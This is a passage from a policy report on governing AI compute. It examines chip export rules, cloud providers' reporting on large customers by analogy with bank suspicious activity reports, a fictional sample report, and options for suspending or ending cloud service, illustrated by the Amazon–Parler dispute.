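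The January 2026 rule covers exporters who want case-by-case review of a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau. Suppose an American exporter wants to sell H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of certain remote users the Shanghai company intends to serve. The list covers users who are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The exporter gets the names from the Shanghai company or another party to the deal. It must also submit a description of the Shanghai company's know-your-customer procedures, which have to prevent remote access by military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted parties.

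The cloud company reports to the exporter, and the exporter reports to the bureau. The remote users do not report to anyone. The list of remote users has no minimum rental size, so it includes a student who plans to rent one chip as well as a laboratory that plans to rent 4,000. For a public cloud with thousands of Chinese customers, the list could be very long.

The exporter must also verify that the cloud company will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless the bureau authorises it. This is an unusual assurance for a chip seller to give, since it has no access to the machines once they arrive.

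The list describes intentions on the day of the application. Exporters have a general duty to tell the bureau when a material fact changes, but the exporter may never hear that the Shanghai company took on a large new user six months later. The bureau says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but confirming a list of users inside China would be hard. Compiling the list could also take exporters longer than the bureau estimated, which was about 17 minutes per application, or 28.3 extra hours in total for 100 more applications a year.

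The November 2026 rule waives the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if the recipient has a US headquarters or ultimate parent, "provided certain reporting requirements are met", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or company transferring the chips within the country must report. If an American cloud company receives 10,000 chips in Malaysia, the sender therefore files the report about it. Because a shipment triggers the duty, the bureau should learn that the chips went to Malaysia, but not necessarily who rents them a year later.

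Some other export programmes come closer to regular reporting on customers. Foreign data centers approved in advance by the Bureau of Industry and Security must report twice a year on their chip inventory and how they use the computing, according to Export Compliance Daily in 2024. Chip factories have had a similar duty since the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Certain chip designers had to give the factory information about themselves, and the factory had to report it to the bureau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes these reports as quarterly. Requiring a supplier to report regularly to the government on its own customers would therefore have precedent in this industry.

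The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, also used size as a trigger. One part of it would have required exporters to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. That is about 200 H100s.

### What a regulator would gain

The start-up in Texas may be a company that no newspaper has covered and no investor has announced. If so, the fact that it exists and rents 10,000 chips is probably the most useful single item in the scheme for a regulator, and the provider can send it with very little effort.

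A regulator can also add up reports from different providers, which would expose a customer that rents 2,000 chips from each of five. This works only if all five report the customer, and none would if providers had to report only customers with more than 5,000 chips. Bank customers avoided reports in the same way, by splitting their cash into deposits of $9,000, and Congress made it a crime to split deposits for that purpose. A compute law could include a similar offence. Splitting chips across five providers also makes it hard to train one model on all of them, though the customer could still run finished models well.

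To match the reports, the regulator would also need a registration number for each customer, which the 2024 proposal did not require.

Early notice is more useful to some regulators than to others. Suppose the Seoul laboratory signs on 1 March, trains from April to June, and releases its model in September. Under the 2024 proposal's deadline, Commerce would know by 16 March. A government that first learned of the model at its release would find out about six months later, too late to ask about security before training started.

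### Overlap with what developers disclose

Developers of the largest models already owe governments some information of their own.

| Law | Who reports | What the government receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents; from those with revenue above $500 million, also summaries of risks from using models internally | 15 days after discovering an incident; summaries normally every three months |
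| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above a similar compute line with revenue over $500 million | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notice that the model meets the threshold; technical documents on request, including the computing used | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the developer knows it will |

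SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, and both state laws require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. None of the three laws requires a company to report on a customer because it rents chips to that customer. Google has duties under these laws because it develops models, and those duties would be the same if it had no cloud business.

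The start-up in Texas could fall outside all of these laws. Its declared training run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations is a quarter of California's threshold. If the model is really a chatbot and the start-up offers it in Europe, the start-up should notify the European Commission, perhaps before training ends. If it sells only to Americans or keeps the model to itself, it need not notify any government. A regulator could still learn of the run in those cases if the start-up's cloud provider had to report it.

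For developers that do disclose, a provider's report offers a partial check. Suppose the start-up tells the Commission that its chatbot took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the European threshold. Its provider's records show that it rented 8,000 chips for 91 days, enough for about three times as many operations. Failed runs or idle chips might explain the difference, but the Commission would have a reason to ask about it.

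The check can suggest that a developer understated its computing, but a low figure from one provider does not show how much computing the developer used in total, because the developer may have used another provider or its own chips. The check also does not help with most of what SB 53 covers. A cloud provider does not know whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons, or whether an incident took place. To make the comparison, a regulator would also need both documents, and the developer's notice goes to Brussels while a report under a US rule would go to Washington.

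### Secrets, unread reports and duplication

A serious objection from cloud customers is that a regulator receiving every report would hold the size and dates of the whole industry's next training runs in one place, where a spy could get them all with a single break-in. The Commerce Department is a plausible target, since hackers linked to China got into the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023. The US law that makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority would not prevent such a breach.

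A better reply is to collect less. A short report could give the customer's name and registration number, the month the rental starts and a range for the number of chips, and leave out card numbers and internet addresses. The regulator could then ask about the few customers that puzzle it. But coarser reports are less useful for checking developers. A range of "5,000 to 10,000 chips", for example, can hide a discrepancy of up to a factor of two.

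The reports would be few enough for a regulator to read, which weakens another objection, that nobody would read them. US banks file around 20 million cash reports a year, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about one in twenty of those filed over a decade. By comparison, if there were 400 high-compute customers, as assumed earlier, and providers reported on each one quarterly, the regulator would receive 1,600 reports a year. At three hours each, reviewing them would take 4,800 hours a year, the work of fewer than three full-time staff.

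Recruiting three people who can tell from chip-hours whether a customer is training a protein model or a chatbot may be harder than funding their salaries. Providers would also need someone to answer their questions, such as what "could result" means. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement of export controls while engaging less with industry. A provider that cannot get an answer will report everyone to be safe, which makes the reports more numerous and less informative.

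Even an unread report has some value, because an investigator can search it later. The Singapore server case began with an anonymous tip. A regulator who received a similar tip about a cloud customer could check the reports that afternoon to see which providers served it, instead of writing to every provider.

Reports about the famous developers would duplicate available information, as critics complain. For example, a report from CoreWeave that OpenAI rents many chips for training would repeat what has already been announced publicly. A law could excuse the provider when the customer has already given the same regulator the same facts, and ask the provider only to confirm the total chip-hours once a year. The waiver should depend on what the customer has filed rather than on how well known it is. The listed drug company is also well known, but if it spent three months training a large model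 on 8,000 chips, it might not have to file a developer's report with anyone in the United States.

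## Reports of suspicious activity

A regulator could learn from a routine report that a reseller rents 5,000 chips, but not that the provider's staff think the reseller is lying about its clients. Banks raise such suspicions in suspicious activity reports (SARs).

### When a bank must file

Suppose a bakery that usually deposits about $3,000 a week receives $80,000 from a company in Cyprus and sends it to a stranger the next morning. The federal rule, which appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires the bank to file a SAR if the sums involved total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

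- the money comes from crime, or someone is trying to hide where it came from
- the customer is trying to evade the bank reporting rules, for example by splitting up cash deposits
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not what this customer would normally do, and the bank has looked at the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

The bakery fits the last description, and the bank can file without knowing which crime, if any, the payment involves. The rule also covers attempted transactions, so a bank may have to report a customer who abandons one when asked for documents.

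The bank must file a report within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it needs the extra time to identify a suspect. If a serious violation is ongoing, it must also telephone a law enforcement agency immediately. It must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request.

The bank must not tell the customer about the report. Its staff may not disclose it, or anything that would reveal that it exists, even in response to a subpoena. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing, and endanger the people who file. The statement also clarifies that the bank may ask the bakery where the $80,000 came from, or explain that it is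 closing the account over suspected fraud. The bakery's owner might guess that the bank has filed a report, but discussing the underlying facts does not break the rule.

Federal law protects the bank and its employees from liability to anyone for filing a report, or for failing to tell the person named in it. The protection also covers reports that the bank was not required to make.

### What happens to the reports

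Suspicious activity reports go to FinCEN, which keeps them in a database with the routine cash reports. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database with FinCEN's tool, and some federal agencies search the data through their own systems. Together they ran 63.9 million searches that year. FinCEN's analysts also wrote roughly 540 reports for investigators and other users.

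Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year. According to Egan and Heim, the 2024 federal budget provided for 350 FinCEN staff, which would mean nearly 14,000 SARs per employee. Most reports therefore stay in the database until an investigator searches for a name.

### Evidence that SARs are useful

The number of suspicious activity reports has risen for decades. Banks and similar institutions filed about 163,000 in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act*. By 2025 they were filing about 2.19 million a year, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). These figures exclude reports from casinos, stockbrokers and other businesses.

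Investigators value the database. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or expand an existing case. The question covered cash reports as well as SARs, and respondents had little reason to call the reports useless because they get them for free. FinCEN's own survey found that 90% of about 1,400 users thought the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

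Banks see less evidence that law enforcement uses their reports. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of the institute's members about their activity in 2017. They reviewed some 16 million automated alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median bank had law enforcement follow up on 4% of its SARs. This figure understates how much SARs were used, because an agent can read one in the database without contacting the bank.

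Figures from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) help reconcile these results. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had a bank report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. About nine in ten of the cases that began with a bank report began with a SAR. The reports added detail about a known suspect much more often than they prompted an investigation.

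Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) that investigators could get such details with a warrant once they have a suspect. The 275 is an estimate of IRS investigations that began with a report, but it appears to count only SARs. Including the other reports would raise it to about 308. Either number is tiny next to 28.7 million, but it covers only one agency's investigations, while the 28.7 million includes every report filed in the country. FinCEN does not say how many FBI cases began with a report. In a later audit, GAO concluded that federal agencies would understand their results better if they tracked outcomes consistently.

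A compute regulator would have far fewer investigations under way than the agencies that use bank reports, so it would less often need to look up a name in the reports it receives. Those reports would have to start new investigations, whereas bank reports more often support existing ones.

### Crying wolf

Banks may file too many reports because the law punishes them for missing a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees the report but not the signal, chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report.

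Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will flag 9 of the 10 laundering transactions and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged transaction is laundering is:

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%

Among the other 892 transactions only one is laundering, a chance of about 0.11%.

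Suppose also that a report costs the bank $500 in staff time, and that the government has a 10% chance of uncovering laundering the bank failed to report. Reporting a transaction is then cheaper than staying silent if:

chance of laundering × 10% × fine > $500

The bank will report a flagged transaction if the fine is above $60,000, and an unflagged one if the fine is above about $4.5 million. A fine of $1 million therefore makes the bank report only the 108 flagged transactions. If lawmakers raise it to $10 million, the bank reports all 1,000. The government then has a report on every launderer, but only 1 report in 100 is about laundering, which is no better than picking transactions at random.

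Takáts recommends lower fines, and perhaps a fee for each report so that banks bear some of the cost of needless ones. In the model, fines should also fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which already makes a bank that fails to report more likely to be caught. Lawmakers who feared an AI catastrophe might do the opposite and set enormous fines.

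American experience up to 2006 fitted the model. Fines grew, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file suspicious activity reports. Banks filed more reports, yet money-laundering prosecutions fell while estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This pattern is suggestive, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 11 attacks.

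Italian evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with changes at banks they did not inspect. Inspections led to more reports, both high-quality and poor, mainly when supervisors followed up with some kind of action. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which carries out many of these inspections.

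The two findings are compatible. In the example above, raising the fine from $10,000 to $100,000 makes a lazy bank start reporting the transactions it has flagged, while raising it from $1 million to $10 million makes a nervous bank report everything.

US regulators have recently tried to reassure banks. In October 2025, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) confirmed that a bank need not file a SAR merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, review a customer again after each SAR, or document a decision not to file. Under a rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026, regulators would generally take major action against a bank with an established programme only for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

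The $5,000 threshold may also rise. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), lawmakers pointed out in June 2026 that the SAR thresholds had not changed since the 1990s. In September the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). FinCEN estimates that doubling the SAR threshold would have cut banks' 2018 filings by 21%. Firms still face large penalties, however. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the stockbroking firm UBS Financial Services was fined $125 million in August for wilful violations.

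### What would look suspicious in a data center

A compute rule could require cloud providers to report activity that is unusual for the customer and has no reasonable explanation. Three situations would probably account for most reports.

| Sign | What the provider might see | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use contradicts the declaration | A customer that declared weather simulations trains on 4,000 chips for a month | Its research plan changed |
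| Unexplained funding | A start-up that has raised $5 million prepays $60 million | It has closed a funding round in private |
| Hidden final user | A reseller with many small clients on its list has all its chips working on one job | It has just signed a large client |

Each innocent explanation is easy to ask about, so the provider should normally ask before it files.

A provider that assumes someone else has already checked a customer's funding may be wrong. The customer's bank must file suspicious activity reports (SARs), but the investment funds behind a start-up may not have to. According to a notice on govinfo, the Treasury has delayed this requirement for investment advisers until January 2028.

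Egan and Heim suggest further warning signs for the government to consider, including a request for far more computing than today's leading models need, senior managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from such a country. It is reasonable to ask a customer about these signs, but they are poor grounds for suspicion. Any laboratory trying to build the world's best model may ask for more computing than its rivals, and a manager's post at a Shanghai university is not evidence of wrongdoing.

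Thirty days is too long to wait for a report, because a customer with 10,000 chips could finish training a large model in that time. A compute rule might allow five working days and require an immediate phone call if the suspicious work is still running. It should also cover attempted purchases, because a customer who abandons a purchase when asked about its owners can go to another provider.

### The missing list of crimes

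Copying the bank system has a more basic problem, which comes out when the argument is set out in steps:

1. A useful report must point to something the authorities can act on.
2. Banks can point to crimes such as fraud, drug trafficking and terrorist financing, and hiding the origin of criminal money is itself a crime.
3. Training a large AI model is usually lawful, even in secret.
4. A cloud provider will therefore often have a strange customer but no offence to suspect.

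The bakery example is consistent with the first step because, although the bank did not have to name a crime, an investigator who reads the SAR can look for a fraud. By contrast, an investigator who learns that a protein company is training a chatbot has nothing to look for, because companies are free to change their plans. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for halting dangerous training runs worldwide, that inspectors cannot tell what counts as a breach without clear rules.

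The second step is sound, but the third is less true than it was. A provider can now suspect a breach of the November 2026 remote access rule or of sanctions law, and using rented servers to break into other computers is a crime almost everywhere. Lawmakers could add to this short list of violations by making false declarations of purpose an offence. The list covers most of the export-control cases described so far.

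A duty to report suspected crimes does not cover an American start-up that is open about who owns it, breaks no law, and trains a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. To cover this case, lawmakers would have to define a risk instead of a crime. They might define it as a training run above a set size that the customer refuses to explain to the regulator, or as a run that the customer appears to have disguised as something else.

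The form could then require the provider to choose a listed violation or a listed risk. If neither applied, the provider would not file. This would exclude reports based on vague unease about a foreign surname or an unpopular line of research. It would also make clear to the customer's lawyers and the courts that a risk report is not an accusation of a crime.

### Would cloud providers cry wolf?

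Takáts assumes that a bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short report. This is much less of a problem for compute. If there were only 400 high-compute customers, an official could call the provider about each report and learn what it left out. Reporting all 400 would still make the reports less useful, because the regulator would have a list of large renters, which it already gets from routine reports, and would not know which of them worried their providers.

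Silence may be a greater danger than noise. For a bank, the main cost of a SAR is staff time. The Bank Policy Institute puts it at 21.41 hours on average, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. A cloud provider could lose the customer. Suppose it expects $35 million in profit from a contract and thinks a report carries a 20% chance of ending it. The report then has an expected cost of $7 million. If the provider is 50% sure of a violation and has a 10% chance of being caught for staying silent, the fine needed to make it report is:

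$7 million ÷ (50% × 10%) = $140 million

A reporting fee would make this worse. More thorough investigation and secrecy would both help more. Raising the chance of detection to 50% reduces the necessary fine to $28 million, and a customer that never hears about a report is less likely to leave over it.

### Who would read the reports

Egan and Heim would have the Commerce Department run the scheme. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security knows export law and has its own investigators. The bureau would also need engineers who can judge whether a network trace looks like one training run or many, and people who can trace payments through shell companies. FinCEN has the payments expertise and decades of practice in handling confidential reports, but no obvious experience with AI chips. The FBI would want to handle the cases that involve hacking.

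A provider should not have to decide which agency to report a suspicion to. One office at Commerce could receive every report, judge the technical evidence, and pass on payment trails to FinCEN and suspected hacking to the FBI. With so few reports, the office could also tell each provider whether its suspicion was right, which would help the provider's staff write better reports.

### Secrecy between engineers who talk every day

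Engineers at a specialist GPU cloud may exchange messages with a large customer all day, whereas a bank clerk may never meet the owner of a business that banks there. If a compliance officer told those engineers about a report, they would have to keep working with people they knew were under suspicion, and one of them could easily reveal the report to the customer.

Secrecy is still worthwhile when the suspected violation is deliberate. A customer that learned of a report could copy its half-trained model to another provider and delete the evidence within hours. The provider could reduce the risk of a leak by telling only its compliance staff and lawyers about the report. Engineers would pass on what they noticed, and ask the customer ordinary technical questions, without learning whether anyone had filed a report. FinCEN's September statement makes a similar distinction, allowing discussion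 of the facts but not of the report.

CoreWeave's contract requires it to try to warn OpenAI before making a legally required disclosure. A SAR-style ban on telling customers about reports would forbid that warning, so contracts with such terms would need to change, or the law would have to override them.

Honest customers can fairly complain that a laboratory renting from a competitor could be accused in secret and never get to answer. The provider could be required to ask for an explanation before reporting, unless asking would tip off a suspect, so that the laboratory could respond to the facts. The secrecy could also expire, for example two years after the regulator closed the case without action.

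### What protection providers would need

A provider that reported a customer today might face a lawsuit for breach of confidence or disclosure of trade secrets. It might also violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, except in emergencies and a few other cases. A compute statute would therefore have to expressly permit the report and protect the provider from claims by the customer.

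The protection should cover voluntary reports, as it does for banks, because a provider is often unsure whether its suspicion is strong enough to require a report. It should not cover reports the provider knows are false. Otherwise, a cloud company could safely file a false report to delay a competitor.

Under export controls, reporting a customer could expose the provider itself to liability, a problem banks mostly avoid. Under the November rule, the data center's operator may itself need a licence, so a report that a customer is secretly Chinese could amount to a confession. It would also be written proof that the provider had the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement. A well-advised provider might therefore choose not to investigate. Lawmakers could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the provider for the period before it was filed, while leaving the provider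 liable if it had ignored earlier warnings.

Providers would also benefit from permission to share information about suspicious customers. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering with legal protection. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified that the protection covers real-time alerts, as Hill (2026) reported in *FinCEN Says Banks May Exchange Fraud Alerts In 'Real Time'*. Cloud providers that discuss a shared customer might worry about antitrust law, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what they can say. A narrow permission could cover the customer's identity and the reason for concern, but not prices or research plans.

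### A fictional report

The companies and events in this sample are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed by | Northfell Cloud, a US company, for its data center in Norway, on 14 March |
| Subject | Quillmark Compute, a Singapore reseller renting 4,000 H100s |
| Ground | Suspected violation: unlicensed supply of computing to a company with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country |
| Declared use | About 40 university groups, none with more than 200 chips and none from a listed country |
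| Observations | Since 2 March, 3,200 of the chips have exchanged data as one group. On 9 March, a user asked for technical help from the email address of a Shenzhen AI company. A Hong Kong company that is not on Quillmark's ownership chart paid the March bill. |
| Customer's explanation | On 11 March, we asked who was using the 3,200 chips. Quillmark said it was a confidential client in Japan and would not name it. |
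| Innocent possibilities | The Japanese client may employ a contractor in Shenzhen. The Hong Kong company may be a payment agent. |
| Our judgement | The Shenzhen company is probably the user. A signed contract with a Japanese client would change our view. |
| Unknown | Who owns the model, and what data it is learning from |
| Urgency | The work is continuing. We telephoned the agency on 13 March and have preserved the network records. |

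The 3,200 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 51 million, more than four times the threshold in the November rule, so Northfell can name a violation. If an American start-up had declared protein work but used the same chips to train a chatbot, the network records might have looked identical. Northfell would then have had nothing to write beside "Ground" unless the law had made false declarations an offence or defined a relevant risk.

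### What the provider's judgement adds

Almost every fact in the sample was already in Northfell's files. The declared use was in the contract, the group of 3,200 chips in the network data, and the payment in the finance team's records. An investigator with a legal order could have collected them all. But the judgement that the Shenzhen company is "probably the user" is not in any contract or meter reading. It depends on Northfell having asked Quillmark a question and found the answer unconvincing.

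This is new information for the regulator, which receives it before having any other reason to ask about Quillmark. The provider gains less, though someone has to compare the email with the payment to write the report.

The judgement may be wrong. Northfell's staff know how training runs behave, but they may know little about how shell companies work, and they have a commercial interest in believing their customer. A report that separates observations from conclusions, as the sample does, lets the regulator use the observations even if it rejects the conclusions.

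Few reports would concern the listed drug company or OpenAI, whose owners and sources of money are largely known. An unexplained payment to a private start-up is more likely to prompt a report. Reports about resellers would probably be the most valuable, since network data can point to a hidden user.

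## Refusing, suspending and ending service

Suppose the start-up in Texas is running 10,000 chips when its provider learns that a British Virgin Islands company owns 60% of the start-up. The provider asks who owns that company, and the start-up does not answer. The provider has six possible responses, listed from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the provider does | Effect on a training run | Effect on a live product |
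|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Asks a written question with a deadline | None | None |
| No new capacity | Declines further orders | The current run continues, but a larger one may not fit | Works until demand outgrows the chips |
| Cap | Cuts the number of chips or hours below current use | Slows down, or restarts on fewer chips | Slow replies at busy times |
| Workload suspension | Stops one job | Halts at the last saved copy | One product goes offline |
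| Account suspension | Blocks all access but keeps the data | The customer cannot reach its half-trained model | Everything goes offline |
| Termination with a wind-down | Ends the contract on a set date | Must finish or move by then | Must move by then |

The ranking reflects how much service the provider withholds, which does not always match the harm to the customer. A company that suddenly loses its whole account may be worse off than one whose contract ends in 60 days.

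Interrupting a training run usually loses little work, because hardware often fails and developers regularly save copies of the half-trained model. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If the start-up saves a copy every hour and the provider halts its 8,000-chip run without warning, it loses at most 8,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The delay costs more. If the start-up has reserved its 10,000 chips and must pay for them while they are idle, a suspension costs it $480,000 a day.

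A live product is harder to interrupt because its users notice within seconds. If a hospital relies on the start-up's software, a dispute about shareholders could harm patients. Where the law allows, a provider with unresolved doubts should therefore stop new training first and leave existing products running. This may be difficult on bare metal, where the provider cannot stop a single program. It would have to disconnect particular servers instead, so it would need to know which ones run the product.

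### Matching the response to the reason

A customer can fail a check because it refuses to answer, nobody can verify its answers, its answers are false, or the provider has verified the customer but the law forbids serving it.

A start-up may have innocent reasons for not naming its investor. It may have promised the investor confidentiality, or it may not want a cloud company that builds rival models to know who funds it. The provider could let it answer to an outside lawyer or the regulator instead. Meanwhile, the provider should refuse it new capacity, which does little harm if the start-up intends to answer. If the deadline passes, the provider can cap the start-up's usage to add pressure, then suspend service if it still refuses.

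A cap on a customer this large does little to limit what the customer can train. Five thousand H100s running for 91 days supply about 10.9 million chip-hours, nearly four times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3, so a provider that fears the training itself has to stop the job.

A provider should be more patient with answers it cannot verify, because the cause may be a closed ownership register or a slow foreign official. A new customer can wait for access to chips until the check is finished. For an existing customer, the provider could accept other evidence, monitor more closely and hold capacity at its current level. The 2024 proposed IaaS rule similarly suggests "restricted permission or enhanced monitoring" while a provider tries to verify a foreign customer. These interim measures need a time limit, or dishonest customers would have a reason to choose jurisdictions where checks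 never finish.

If an answer is false, the provider's response should depend on what the customer misstated and whether it did so knowingly. A start-up that dropped its protein model and forgot to update its declaration should correct the form. If a customer signed a false statement about who controls it, the provider has reason to doubt everything else the customer said and is justified in suspending the account and preserving the records.

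A provider should first make sure that it has identified the right company, since a sanctions list may contain a similar name. If it has, and it may not lawfully serve that customer, it must stop regardless of any further explanation the customer gives, unless the government grants a licence or allows time to wind down.

Returning the customer's data needs separate thought. A full saved copy of a 60-billion-parameter model, including what the developer needs to resume training, takes up roughly 960 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it would take about 13 minutes to download:

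960 × 8 ÷ 10 = 768 seconds

An honest customer should get those 13 minutes to download its model. If a customer was barred from using the chips at all, letting it download the model would give it what the rule was meant to withhold. A law would have to specify whether the provider returns the model, freezes it or waits for a court.

Suspension can also alert a suspect. Investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open, and FinCEN issued guidance on such requests in 2007. A compute regulator would need a similar way to ask a provider to keep serving a customer temporarily, with legal protection for the provider if it agrees.

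### What cloud contracts allow

Amazon Web Services can end service very quickly under its standard terms. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) examines the agreement that Parler, a social network, accepted in 2018. One clause let either side terminate if the other committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. But Amazon could suspend service for any breach by the customer, and the next clause let it terminate immediately upon notice whenever it had the right to suspend, so the 30-day period gave Parler very little protection.

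Google Cloud's standard terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy before Google suspends service, but Google can suspend it immediately in an emergency or to comply with the law. Microsoft's standard subscription agreement requires Microsoft to give notice before suspending service unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately. The agreement also limits a suspension to the minimum necessary part of the service.

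Customers accused of wrongdoing have weaker rights to retrieve their data. Amazon's standard agreement gives a departing customer 30 days to collect its data, but not if Amazon terminates for cause. Microsoft normally keeps data available for 90 days after a subscription ends. But if a customer does not resolve the reasons for a suspension within 60 days, Microsoft may terminate the subscription and delete the data without that 90-day period. The largest AI developers negotiate their own terms, which may be very different.

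These clauses deal mostly with unpaid bills, security threats and misuse. A customer that declines to name its investors may not have breached its contract, so a provider that suspended it could itself be in breach. A law on enhanced due diligence would have to give providers the right to suspend customers that don't answer a question, or require providers to write that right into their contracts.

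### Powers and deadlines in US rules

The 2024 proposal set out how the Commerce Secretary could order providers to restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons or countries, as Trump's 2021 executive order allows. The Secretary would have had to consult other departments, publish written reasons, and weigh the harm to legitimate business. For an order against a particular person, the Secretary would also have considered whether a milder measure would be enough. Each order would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

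The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal is inconsistent about when an order takes effect. Under the introduction, it takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the draft text, it takes effect as soon as the Secretary issues it, but providers don't have to act for 180 days. A hacker can change servers in an afternoon, and a high-compute customer could finish a training run within the 180 days. The section also gives the customer no hearing or appeal.

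Providers would have faced a tighter deadline with foreign resellers. The draft text gives a provider 30 days to drop a reseller once it knows that the reseller has not fixed a faulty identity programme. The bureau's introduction seems stricter, since it starts the 30 days when the provider first receives evidence of the failure. In 30 days, a reseller with 4,000 chips could supply:

4,000 × 24 × 30 = 2.88 million chip-hours

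That is slightly more than DeepSeek reported for V3, so 30 days is a long time if the reseller is hiding one large user. But forty honest university groups renting from the same reseller would have little time to find chips elsewhere.

The procedure for a reseller that failed to report large training runs would have been more gradual. The provider would have notified the reseller of the alleged violation and asked for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller did not provide that proof, the provider would have had to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. This is a better model for most failed checks, because the customer knows what it must do to regain service.

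Under the November 2026 remote access rule, data centers that keep serving covered companies without a licence after the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That threatens their future supply of chips, which may matter more to them than any single customer.

A Norwegian data center renting 1,000 H100s to a Shenzhen company could apply for the licence, end the contract, or cap the customer at 750 chips. The cap would bring the total to about 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, if the data center had no other covered customers to count. It should not wait until the last week to decide, because the bureau may still be considering its application when the 90 days run out. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also has a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way, but it covers chip deliveries, not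 customers' access to chips.

### Amazon and Parler, 2021

Parler attracted many supporters of President Trump and moderated their posts lightly. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler by email that posts on its platform encouraged violence and that it had no effective process for removing them. Amazon said it would suspend Parler's service at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Amazon said it had raised its concerns repeatedly over the preceding weeks. Parler said that before this email, Amazon had never told it that it was in material breach.

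Parler sued Amazon on 11 January to get its service back. It did not deny that some posts broke Amazon's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service, finding that the contract probably allowed an immediate cut-off. Parler said the suspension threatened it with extinction, but it had also conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an urgent order. An AI developer that sued over an interrupted training run could have the same difficulty.

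Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported that Parler was using a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website on the day of the ruling. Parler reopened in February with another American host. It lost about five weeks to the suspension while its audience was growing fast.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025

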